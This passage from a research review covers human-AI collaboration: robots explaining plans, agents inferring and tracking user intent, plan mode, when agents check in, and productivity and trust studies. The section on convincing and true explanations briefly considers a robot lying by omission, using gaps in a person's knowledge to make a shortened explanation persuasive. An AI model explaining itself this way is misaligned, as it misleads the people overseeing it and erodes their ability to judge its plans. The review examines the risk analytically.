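| Robot's best plan | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced plan | 8.5 | 1 |
| Expected plan | 16 | 0 |

If these averages applied to a single task, the balanced plan would be worthwhile only if each correction cost the robot at least 2, and the expected plan only if each correction cost at least 7.5.

Balanced plans needed shorter explanations than the robot's best plans, but people asked for explanations about as often with both, since both looked inefficient on their maps. People asked less often when the robot followed the plan they expected, but still did so about a third of the time. The researchers suggest this was because the scoring made people cautious and because people aren't perfect planners. These comparisons include only 25 cases with balanced plans and 40 with expected ones.

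The number of corrections in an explanation is also an imperfect measure of its quality. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that a plan can have several minimal explanations, and that people value some more than others even when the explanations are equivalent in theory.

### When the robot doesn't know what the person knows

In these experiments, the robot knew which map the person had. Sreedharan and colleagues also consider a robot that is unsure about parts of the person's model and assigns each uncertain fact a probability. An explanation's *robustness* is the total probability of the possible models in which it makes the plan look best. A *conformant* explanation works in every possible model, so its robustness is 1.

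Suppose the robot's detour around the pallet goes through a door that used to be locked, and there is an 80% chance that the person knows it is now open. If the robot mentions only the pallet, its explanation has a robustness of 0.8. Mentioning the door as well raises the robustness to 1, but there is an 80% chance that the person already knows the door is open.

The robot needs to check only two models, even when there are so many uncertain facts that checking every possible model would take too long. One model makes the task as hard as the uncertain facts allow, and the other makes it as easy. A plan that works in the hardest model works in all of them, and if a plan is optimal in the easiest, no possible model contains a better one.

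The robot can also ask what the person knows and adapt its explanation to the answer. Asking about the door takes as long as mentioning that it is open, but one answer can make several corrections unnecessary. In the book's rescue example, the conformant explanation contains three corrections, and a commander who already knows that a certain path has collapsed needs none of them.

Recent work uses language models to find the differences through conversation. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that disabled users can't be expected to describe everything they believe about a robot. Its language model predicts where the person's model and the robot's model differ, based on the person's question and the robot's records of objects and its surroundings. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction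 with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a framework in which either partner can start the conversation and either partner's model can change. The person could then also correct a robot that has the wrong kit in mind.

A harder problem arises when the robot's model contains nothing that a person would recognise, as with a neural network that works directly from images. Sreedharan and colleagues propose building a simpler model out of the person's own concepts:

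1. The person names concepts that seem relevant and gives examples of situations where each does and doesn't apply.
2. The system trains a classifier to recognise each concept.
3. It tries actions in a simulator and notes which concepts are present whenever an action succeeds. These become the action's apparent requirements.
4. It uses this model to answer the person's questions.

In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, a character has to jump over a skull to reach a key. If someone asks why the character doesn't just walk left, the simulator shows that this fails, but the person also needs to know that the skull is the reason. If none of the person's concepts can explain the failure, the system detects that it needs another concept.

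### When to speak

A robot that explained every action would soon be annoying. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people when they would want an explanation and what it should contain. A belief-desire-intention robot keeps separate records of its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to. Participants read about such a robot doing something unexpected in a kitchen, such as going to the dishwasher without picking up any cups after someone asked it to load them.

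Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that a person wanted an explanation by 3.3. People preferred explanations that gave the key circumstances, such as the dishwasher door being closed, and rated them 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness. Explanations that listed many of the robot's beliefs scored 3.9, and those that stated only its goal scored 1.6.

Based on these results, the researchers designed an algorithm that stores a set of expected next actions for each action. If the next step in the robot's plan isn't in the set, the robot explains it beforehand, then adds it to the set so that it won't explain the same step again. Each user can have a different set.

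The algorithm checks only pairs of actions, so it can miss surprises that depend on the goal. A robot that has often gone from the tape to the tool aisle while helping with tool kits would treat that move as expected. It would not explain the move when the pallet forced it to go the same way for bandages. The researchers built a prototype, but the survey tested people's reactions to written scenarios, not the algorithm.

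If the person doesn't know what the robot is doing, describing the robot's plan in order can waste their time. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025), the robot first mentions the actions that best distinguish its true plan from the others the person considers possible. At the packing table, it would say "I will fetch bandages" before "I will fetch tape," because only the bandages reveal which kit it plans to pack.

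In a test of this, ten people read descriptions of a warehouse robot's plans, one action at a time, and tried to pick the robot's goal from three options. With the actions in the most informative order, they were right 85% of the time after about two of nine actions. To do as well, they needed about half the plan in reverse order and almost all of it in the normal order.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether to mention the goal because their participants lacked different information. People in the kitchen study already knew the task and wanted to know why the robot was doing it that way, while people in the warehouse study didn't know the task. The person watching the robot head for the tools may not know either, so the robot should say something like "I'm getting the bandages, but a pallet is blocking the aisle." It should say this before it turns, because afterward the person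 may already have called it back.

### Convincing and true

An explanation may persuade someone even if it is false. The game with 27 commanders provides some evidence that people don't approve every plan that comes with reasons. When an explanation proved only that a plan would work, people usually recognised that it didn't show the plan was the best.

However, the game can't show whether people would notice a false explanation, because every explanation in it was true. It measured whether they drew the right conclusions from true information. Every plan was also workable, although the researchers had warned of a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible one. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but the game never gave them a reason to trust it less. The other two studies measured how useful people found an explanation and how quickly they identified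 a goal.

True explanations can also mislead by leaving things out. A minimally complete explanation includes only enough to make the robot's plan look best, and the Fetch example shows that it may work only because the person doesn't know something else. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could be lying by omission if it uses gaps in someone's knowledge to shorten its explanation. A monotonic explanation avoids this problem because nothing else in the robot's model can undermine it.

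Explaining doesn't protect against mistakes in the robot's model, though. If someone moved the pallet ten minutes ago and the robot hasn't noticed, it will give a clear and complete explanation for a pointless detour. The person at the packing table can look down the aisle and see that it is clear, but a commander outside a collapsed building can't check.

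## How do language-model agents keep to what their users want?

A user who gives a language-model agent a task is often in the same position as the commander outside the building. The agent may visit websites, edit files and run programs for many steps, and the user sees little of this until it reports back. If the agent has misunderstood the request, every later step can build on the mistake.

CLIPS compared at most 12 goals, but the request "order supplies for a first-aid kit" leaves open more than the choice between two kits. It also doesn't specify the budget, the number of people or the delivery date, and the user may not have thought about them. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste and only realised that the brand mattered when they saw the agent going against their preference. The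 agent has to infer such preferences from the conversation, the user's files and what is on the screen.

### Agreeing on a plan

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor have a *plan mode*, in which the agent writes out its steps and waits for the user's approval before it changes anything. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues built one for spreadsheets (*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, 2026), and Microsoft has since added a version to Excel. While planning, the researchers' agent can read the workbook but not edit it. It asks about anything ambiguous, and if the user ignores a question, it states its assumption in the plan. The plan has at most seven one-sentence steps, and the user can edit them, reorder them or run only some of them.

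In February 2026, 24 people each did one task with an agent in plan mode and a similar task with an agent that started work immediately. Some made a budget and a schedule, while others chose a holiday and a film from large tables. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Measure | Plan mode | Immediate action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements that users gave only after seeing edits | 14% | 41% |
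| Turns spent refining the workbook | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Turns in total | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Minutes | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Text generated by the model, in tokens | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| People very satisfied with the workbook | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| People who said it was what they were aiming for | 19 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

People preferred plan mode on almost every question about creativity and collaboration, but the workbooks made with and without it had similar features. Planning moved the discussion earlier and made people feel more in control, but there is no clear evidence that it improved their work. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it produced spreadsheets closer to people's goals, though people's own ratings don't support this. The researchers could have missed a difference in quality, because they counted features and didn't have anyone grade the workbooks for accuracy or usefulness.

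Most of the change came from the agent's questions. People answered 88 of its 99 questions, but only 10 of the 24 people changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly. Fourteen praised the ability to edit it, though. The plans may have been good, or people may have approved them without much thought. A test with deliberately flawed plans could distinguish these explanations. Plan mode also suited some people better than others, and the nine who gave the most requirements at the start enjoyed the other agent more.

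A plan that the user approves once can't reflect what the user or the agent learns later. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a research assistant inside a document editor, keeps the plan open to changes throughout the work. The plan looks like a bulleted list. The user can assign each step to the agent or to themselves, run the steps one at a time or all together, and correct a step's results before the next step uses them. If someone changes a step so much that the later ones no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them.

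Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat window to work on open questions from their own projects. Both ran the same agent, based on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Participants found Cocoa easier to steer (a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3; p = 0.005), but there was no significant difference in ease of use or in how useful the results were. Participants spent 34% of the session passively reading the agent's output with Cocoa, compared with 54% with the chat window.

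Cocoa's users edited 28 of the 86 steps in its plans, often because an earlier result had given them a new idea. For example, one person repeated a search to cover the journals and conferences they preferred, then changed the rest of the plan to match. In the lab, most users gave every step to the agent, but when seven of them used Cocoa for a week, they kept more steps for themselves, such as developing the main idea of a project. One-off lab sessions may therefore exaggerate how much people want to delegate.

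The evidence of improved work is stronger for *DocuTeam*, in which several agents watch a document and start discussions when a change raises an issue. Twenty people wrote event plans with it and with a similar team of agents that spoke only when prompted. Independent raters judged the *DocuTeam* plans more novel, relevant and specific. With *DocuTeam*, people also sent 46% fewer messages to steer the agents and made 39% more changes to the document. The agents commented on the work as it developed instead of submitting a plan for approval, so the result doesn't show that reviewing an agent's plan improves quality.

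### Predicting when the user will step in

Instead of asking for approval at fixed points, an agent could predict when its user is about to intervene. To study this, Huq and colleagues recorded 20 people doing 20 web tasks each with CowPilot, an agent that lets the user pause it or take over at any step. People stepped in when the agent made a mistake, went against a preference or struggled with a complicated page. The researchers grouped them by how often they stepped in, how much they did, how late they did it and whether they then handed control back:

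- **Hands-off** users let the agent do nearly everything.
- **Collaborative** users stepped in selectively and fairly early, then returned control.
- **Hands-on** users stepped in often, mostly later in the task, and alternated with the agent.
- **Takeover** users stepped in rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves.

The researcher chooses how many groups the clustering method returns, in this case four. The groups are a useful description of this sample, but it includes only 20 people, so other users may not fit them.

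The researchers then trained two models to answer either "ask the user" or "continue" before each of the agent's steps. Each model's input is what has happened so far, the current page and the action the agent proposes. They trained the models on 1,247 recorded steps and tested them on 251 others. False alarms and missed interventions both lower the F1 score in the table, as in ProAgentBench.

| Method | Steps predicted correctly | F1 score for interventions |
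|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B before training | 23.9% | 0.264 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 85.3% | 0.302 |
| LLaVA 8B before training | 18.3% | 0.000 |
| LLaVA 8B after training | 81.7% | 0.296 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without this training | 68.1% | 0.286 |
| Always continue | 85.3% | 0.000 |
| Always ask | 14.7% | 0.257 |

Huq and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61.4–63.4%, meaning percentage points over the same model before training. That baseline is very weak. A rule that never asks the user is as accurate as the best trained model, because people intervened at only about 15% of the steps. The F1 scores are more informative, but they show only a small advantage over always asking, and the test included only about 37 interventions.

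The researchers added the trained model to CowPilot so that the agent asked users only when they seemed likely to intervene. Sixteen people answered six questions about matters such as effort, control and speed, and rated this version 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated plain CowPilot. But participants weren't randomly assigned to a version, and 12 of the 16 had never used the original. The other four were the only ones of the original 20 participants who accepted an invitation to return, and they may have liked the agent more to begin with. The result is encouraging, but it's unclear how much of the increase came from better timing.

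A model trained this way also learns when people do step in, which may differ from when they should. If a user misses a mistake, the model learns from the recording to continue. ProAgentBench had a similar limitation. Hands-off users never stepped in, so the researchers left them out of the training, although they may need warnings most.

### When the request changes

People also change what they want during a conversation. Suppose someone asks an agent to order a first-aid kit for six people, then adds that it must cost less than $100, then changes the number of people to ten. Finally, they ask for a tool kit instead, on the same budget. The agent has to keep the budget, stop looking for first-aid supplies and work out whether the number of people still matters.

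Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested how well models cope when a user adds a detail, revises a detail or switches to a related task. They started from benchmark problems with known answers and worked backwards, inventing earlier requests that could have led to each problem. The last message always completes the original problem, so the benchmark's checker can mark the final answer. Each conversation in the main test contained two changes of each kind.

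| Model | School maths | Database queries | Search | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% → 82.0% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 68% | 55% → 52% | 86% → 72% |

The first figure in each cell is the score when the model received the whole problem at once, and the second is the score after six changes. In maths, switching tasks lowered scores the most. GPT 5.5 solved 96% of the problems after two new details and 97% after two revisions, but only 87.5% after two switches. The models did even worse when more changes followed a switch, which suggests that they had trouble combining what was still relevant from the old task with what the user had said since.

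Part of the problem is that models lose track of the request. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two new details but 82% after two switches. However, knowing the request isn't always enough. In the database test, GPT 5.5 scored 80% without the earlier conversation and 65% after task switches. When the researchers restated everything the user currently wanted at each turn, it scored 75%. The remaining loss probably came from old material still in the conversation, so a user who changes tasks may do better to start a new conversation with the full request.

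The users in this test were scripts, whereas a real person might notice a misunderstanding and correct it. Some of the lowest scores also reflect the test's limits. Three models scored zero on software repairs after six changes, but one of them, GPT 5.1, often used all 100 tool calls it was allowed per turn. The researchers allowed two other models 200. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested and may handle these changes better.

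### Training for the whole conversation

Models misjudge requests partly because their training may reward each reply by itself. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of guessing the right kit. The final result is worth 1 if the guess is right and 0.7 if the user has to correct it, so guessing is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 on average. If asking first leads to the right kit but lowers that value by 0.05, it is worth 0.95. But a system that scores only the immediate reply gives the question no credit, because the question doesn't deliver a kit.

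CollabLLM, a training method that Shirley Wu and colleagues published in 2025, simulates how a conversation might continue and rewards the model's reply for what those continuations achieve. This encourages the model to find out what the user wants before it attempts an answer.

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, go further and train the assistant to predict the user's next message. In each round, the assistant can ask a question, write a draft or submit its last draft as final. If it writes a draft, it does the following before the user sees anything:

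1. It predicts how the user would reply to the draft.
2. A fixed set of rules classifies the predicted reply as satisfied or unsatisfied.
3. If the reply is unsatisfied, the assistant revises the draft and predicts again, up to three times.
4. It shows the user the last version.

During training, a simulated user replies to every draft, including those the assistant discards, and the assistant learns to predict these replies. It also earns a reward for the quality of the final result, minus a small penalty for the user's time and effort. The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the larger Qwen3-32B simulated the user.

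| Method | Maths problems solved | Coding tests passed | Writing: overlap with target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 69.1% | 34.0% | 13.7 |
| Trained with the reward only | 74.1% | 48.9% | 17.9 |
| Drafting and revising, without learning from replies | 77.8% | 47.0% | 18.0 |
| Full method | 79.6% | 51.1% | 19.1 |

On maths, using the same routine without learning from replies gave the assistant about two thirds of the full method's advantage over reward training. Prediction training added the rest, and it accounted for nearly all of the advantage on writing and all of it on coding, though the differences in coding scores are smaller than the statistical uncertainty. Prediction training also reduced the number of replies the user had to write by 8% on coding and 17% on writing. Training the assistant to ask more questions lowered its scores in all three areas.

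These results are hard to generalise because the user was simulated. In the maths test, the simulated user knew the correct answer and kept the conversation going until the assistant found that answer or ran out of turns, which few real users could do. Zeng and colleagues say a study with people is the most important next step. The method also revises a draft only when it predicts a complaint, so it could help with the wrong brand of toothpaste, which the user would notice, but not with a calculation error that the user would miss.

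### A lasting record of goals

A single conversation may not show why the user wants a result, even if the assistant follows it perfectly. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) propose that workplace AI systems keep a lasting record of people's goals. This record would be a network that links small tasks to the larger aims they serve and marks which goals the user has endorsed and which the system has only inferred. If someone asks for a summary of a report, for example, the agent could check whether they are preparing for a meeting or drafting a proposal, and format the summary accordingly.

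Molinaro and colleagues want the system to suggest goals for this record and the person to revise and approve them, because people often leave out objectives that they later recognise as important, and the system can't see priorities that have left no trace in messages or files. But approving a goal may not be enough to make it the person's own. Molinaro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chi and colleagues in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on equally relevant, better-worded goals from an AI. If people approve suggested goals as readily as the spreadsheet users approved plans, the record could fill up with goals they don't really hold.

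Privacy is also a problem, because the record would connect employees, AI systems and the organisation. A list of an employee's goals and progress would help colleagues coordinate, but it could also help a manager monitor the employee. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that the system would need safeguards against this. They propose the system but haven't tested a working version.

*IntentLint* (Feng, Zhao and Crisan, 2026) already does something similar for teams of data analysts. It infers an analyst's intent from a shared notebook and the analyst's requests, then writes it as a rule for the analyst to edit or approve. An approved rule applies to the whole team. If a colleague's next request conflicts with it, the system warns that colleague before the AI writes any code. In a study with 16 people, this improved participants' awareness of what their collaborators intended. The rules cover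 one project, so they are easier to keep up to date than a record of someone's entire working life.

A system can also learn from a user's past behaviour without asking them to approve anything. *IntPro* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to infer what a user wants from their current action and, when the action is ambiguous, to consult records of similar situations. For example, a reader who highlights a technical term might want a definition or a comparison with related terms. IntPro writes out possible explanations of the reader's intent and searches the reader's history for records with similar explanations, because the reader may have wanted different things from similar passages.

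IntPro also learns when the history is worth consulting. For each training example, the model makes eight attempts, and *s* is the share that succeed. The reward favours consulting the history if:

accuracy with the history − accuracy without it > s − 0.5

If the model already succeeds 90% of the time, the reward favours the history only if it raises accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. If the model succeeds 20% of the time, the reward favours the history unless it lowers accuracy by 30 points or more. Adding this part of the reward to the same training raised accuracy by 1.67 to 6.58 points across three datasets and three models. The best version identified 51% of readers' intents, 70% of intents in scripted dialogue and 80% of people's reasons for posting on social media.

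Liu and colleagues gave IntPro between 7 and 30 intent labels to choose from, depending on the dataset, so it couldn't express an aim such as "win the school contract by June". IntPro keeps each person's records separate, which is less risky than keeping a record that a whole organisation can consult. But a history shows only what someone usually wants. If they have always ordered the cheapest bandages and now want better ones, an agent could learn this from an endorsed goal, but their history would suggest the cheap ones.

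### How often to check during long tasks

The longer an agent works unattended, the more work an early misunderstanding can waste. Some Cocoa users ran one step at a time, because correcting an early result later would have meant repeating every step after it. Others let the agent continue while they checked its earlier work, since they could still go back and change it.

A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of departing from what the user wants, everything after that is wasted until the next check, and a check takes as much effort as two steps. Checking every 5 steps then loses the equivalent of 0.43 steps for each step of work, mostly on the checks themselves. Checking every 80 steps loses 0.34, mostly on wasted work. The best interval is about 20 steps, which loses 0.20. In general:

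best interval ≈ √(2 × effort of a check ÷ chance of a departure per step)

Because of the square root, an agent that is four times less likely to go wrong should work only twice as long between checks.

An agent should check with the user at the steps that matter most, rather than at even intervals. An agent ordering supplies should confirm how many people the order is for before it compares prices from 40 suppliers, because all the comparisons depend on that number. It should show the user the basket before it pays, however reliable it has been, because an order may be hard to cancel. If the user sends a new request halfway through, the agent should restate the whole task before it continues, because models most often lose track when the task changes.

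The formula also assumes that the user notices every mistake at a check. Users are less likely to do this as the work between checks grows, because they have more to read and remember less of what they asked for. A short list of the agent's assumptions, like the ones in the spreadsheet plans, would probably be easier to check than a full account of its steps.

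## Does this make human-AI teams more productive?

Catching a misunderstanding early saves work, but that doesn't mean a person and an AI get more done together. The answer depends on the comparison. Suppose four arrangements at the packing table gave these illustrative results:

| Who packs | Kits per hour |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 10 |
| Robot alone, with a written order for each kit | 14 |
| Person with a robot that doesn't infer which kit it is | 11 |
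| Person with a robot that does | 12 |

The last team packs 20% more than the person alone, 14% less than the robot alone, and 9% more than the same team without intent inference. People often confuse these comparisons, though each could support a different decision.

Most studies compare the team with the person alone, and fewer also test the AI alone. Evidence on intent inference itself comes mainly from small studies, such as those of AssistanceZero, Bayes-POMCP, and Javdani and colleagues' robot arms. These studies usually compare whole systems that differ in several ways. None of the larger trials below compares the same system with and without intent inference.

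### What the reviews found

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of which used older, non-generative AI. On average, teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners alone. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, teams did worse than the better partner at making decisions but better at creating content, and they usually outperformed both partners when the person was the stronger one. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss compared with the better partner.

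Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. By October 2026 the agents had included 420 papers. The figures below are differences between average scores, divided by how much scores typically vary:

| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
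| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, +0.53 means an average team does better than about 70% of people working alone. The larger loss in the second row doesn't show that teams have got worse, because the old estimate falls within the new one's range of uncertainty.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new review included a test of the AI alone, and results varied widely between experiments. The second comparison is also demanding because it uses whichever partner scored higher, and that score may be high by luck, whereas a manager has to choose before seeing the scores.

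Among the experiments that tested the AI alone, teams beat people working alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the person was. So teamwork improved most on people alone where giving the AI the whole task was also most attractive. Teams did better on both comparisons when the partners divided the work, as when the robot fetches and the person packs. But Vaccaro and colleagues warn that experiments with divided work may also differ from the others in other ways.

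Some human-AI teams outperform both the person and the AI working alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, enough to beat the model. Talking to Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39% alone, still raised people's accuracy by 16 points.

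People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone. In a second set of data, where people received AI advice but couldn't reply to it, they did worse than people working without AI on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation may explain the difference, but the tasks and AI systems also differed.

People whose messages showed more awareness of what the AI knew also gained more from it, though they were no better at answering questions alone. This suggests that the person's picture of the AI matters as well as the AI's picture of the person, which much of the research on collaboration tries to improve. The finding is only an association, because the researchers didn't train anyone to think about the AI's knowledge and measure the effect. Riedl and Weidmann take their results as a sign that people were adapting to the AI while the AI wasn't adapting to them, but both models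 they tested are now old.

### Replacing a colleague with an AI

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied a different choice: whether to pair a worker with an AI or with another person. They randomly assigned the partners and analysed the work of 2,234 people, who had 40 minutes to make as many ads as they could for a think tank's annual report. The AI agent, based on GPT-4o, could chat, write text and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an ad. Participants didn't find out until afterwards whether their partner was human.

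People with an AI partner each submitted 50% more ads than people with a human partner. Because a human pair has two workers, this implies that human pairs produced about a third more ads per team. Independent raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. When the researchers ran about 2,000 of the ads on X, the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in clicks, cost per click or the time readers spent on the report.

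People were assigned AI partners at random, so the AI partner caused these differences. Having an AI partner also led people to send more messages about the task and a smaller share of social ones. In human-AI teams, people who wrote mostly about the task made better ads, while in human pairs, social messages were associated with higher output.

In their abstract, Ju and Aral present communication style as a cause of these results, but people weren't randomly assigned a style, and the two call this part of the analysis correlational in their discussion. Someone used to AI might both give clearer instructions and make better ads. The link with output is also small. Their figures imply that, in a human-AI team, someone who wrote only about the task would submit about half an ad more than someone who never wrote about it.

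This experiment didn't test people or the agent working alone, so its results show what changes when an AI replaces a human partner, but not whether either kind of team outperforms one person.

### Developers who won't work without AI

Trials of software developers do compare work with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers on 246 tasks, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, chance decided whether the developer could use AI. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and METR (2026) ran a follow-up with newer tools from August 2025:

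| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original group, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The first group was slower with AI. Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but neither rules out a small slowdown.

The later trial probably missed much of the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose someone's tasks are equally long, and AI halves the time for a third of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 17% of their time, but a trial that excludes the third it helps with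 would find no saving. METR therefore believes the true speedup is larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how large. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made the time for a single task hard to measure.

In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* described a pilot in which everyone did the same task with AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6. This comparison measures the benefit of a better model, not the person's contribution.

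### Ideas that arrive while people work

None of these trials focused on help that people hadn't asked for. *Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles* (Mukhopadhyay, Salubre and colleagues, 2026) studied such help with 24 people in six groups, who solved escape-room puzzles spread across two screens. Each group played one 20-minute round without AI, one with a "peer" agent that offered ideas, and one with a "facilitator" that summarised the discussion and gave reminders. The AI models that the researchers tried couldn't solve the puzzles alone.

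The peer sometimes helped by giving a timely hint or remembering something for the group. But it also disrupted people's flow, raised their workload and led some groups to depend on it. The facilitator had little effect, and groups often ignored it when its messages were long, repetitive or badly timed.

Six groups are too few to estimate an effect on productivity. The peer also spoke every three minutes, whether or not the group seemed to want help, and only about half of its prepared ideas connected the right parts of the puzzle. A system that used Horvitz's rule would stay silent when an idea was unlikely to be worth the interruption, so the study may be better evidence about badly timed help than about proactive help in general.

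In Yin, Wu and colleagues' *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?* (2026), 15 participants outlined stories while 15 others played the AI and decided when to interrupt. These stand-ins could see the writer's face and screen, hear the writer think aloud, and send, edit or ignore suggestions that a real AI had drafted. Each writer received possible next sentences for 45 minutes, and open-ended questions and proposals about the plot for another 45.

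Yin and colleagues report that the suggestions made writing faster and more creative. However, every session included suggestions, so the study can't show how much they helped compared with writing alone. Comparing the two styles also revealed a conflict between how much the AI contributed and how much control writers felt they had. The conflict was weaker when a suggestion inspired writers to develop their own ideas. Most software knows far less about a writer's intent than someone who can watch and listen to them, so an AI might not get the same results.

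### Agreeing too soon

Better intent inference may make collaboration smoother without improving the result. Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026), in *Alignment-Process-Outcome*, picture a task as a disc with the problem at the centre and the finished solutions around the edge. Distance from the centre represents progress, and direction represents the solution the team is heading for. Partners who understand each other, want to move forward, and favour the same direction may go straight to a mediocre solution. Moderate disagreement slows them down but can lead them to consider more solutions.

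Suppose the quality of a solution is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A team's first solution scores 50 on average, the better of two scores 67, and the best of three scores 75. If the team can recognise the best solution, a second attempt is worthwhile when the time and effort it takes are worth less than 17 points, and a third when they are worth less than 8. Someone packing a standard kit has little to gain from extra attempts. But if they are designing a new kit, a robot that recognises the usual design and quickly completes it may stop them from thinking of a better one.

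Li and colleagues deduce their argument from the disc, where distance and direction are independent by definition. They may not be independent in real work, and the experiments give mixed support. In the advertising study, human-AI teams wrote ads that were more alike, and people who delegated more of the writing produced less varied text. But this measure compared ads across teams, so the ads could be similar because everyone had the same GPT-4o partner, even if each person considered many alternatives. The human-AI teams' text was also better on average, despite being less varied.

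*DocuTeam* fits the argument better, because its agents raised issues during the work and raters found the plans more novel. The escape-room peer shows a drawback, since its ideas gave groups more to consider but also disrupted their work. None of these studies deliberately varied how closely the partners agreed, so the argument remains a hypothesis. If it is right, an assistant should try to understand the person's goal early but be slower to settle on how to reach it.

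### Working together or handing over

As AI gets better at long tasks, a person may save more time by delegating them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure this ability with a *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

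A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length. Suppose such a task would take someone 27 hours alone, or 13 hours if they worked on it with an AI throughout. If they delegate it, they spend 3 hours checking the result and do the whole task themselves if it is wrong. The time they should expect to spend is:

3 + (1 − chance of success) × 27

At a 50% chance of success, delegation takes 16.5 hours of the person's time, so working together is faster. At 80%, delegation takes 8.4 hours and is the faster option. The two take the same time at about 63%. These numbers are illustrative and assume that the check catches every failure.

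That assumption is safest for tasks with checkable answers, where models also do best. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage of the same METR report, describes weaker results on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. These results suggest that people can still contribute, but they could do so by reviewing a finished draft instead of working alongside the model.

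An experiment can test an AI working alone only if someone has already specified the task. The robot in the opening example packed 14 kits an hour because it had a written order for each one. Without the orders, it might pack just as fast but fill many boxes with the wrong items. In Javdani and colleagues' feeding study, the fully autonomous robot was the fastest, but it chose the food itself.

The case for real-time collaboration is therefore strongest when people can't state their goal in advance, or recognise what they want only when they see the work taking shape. If they can give complete instructions and the AI is better at the task, the reviews suggest they should usually hand it over to the AI.

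## How does the system's behaviour change people's trust and reliance?

Handing a task to an AI saves little time if the person checks everything, and it is risky if they check nothing. How much they check depends partly on how far they trust the system. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as accepting advice or leaving an autopilot switched on.

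People can rely on a system too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do.

### Ratings and decisions

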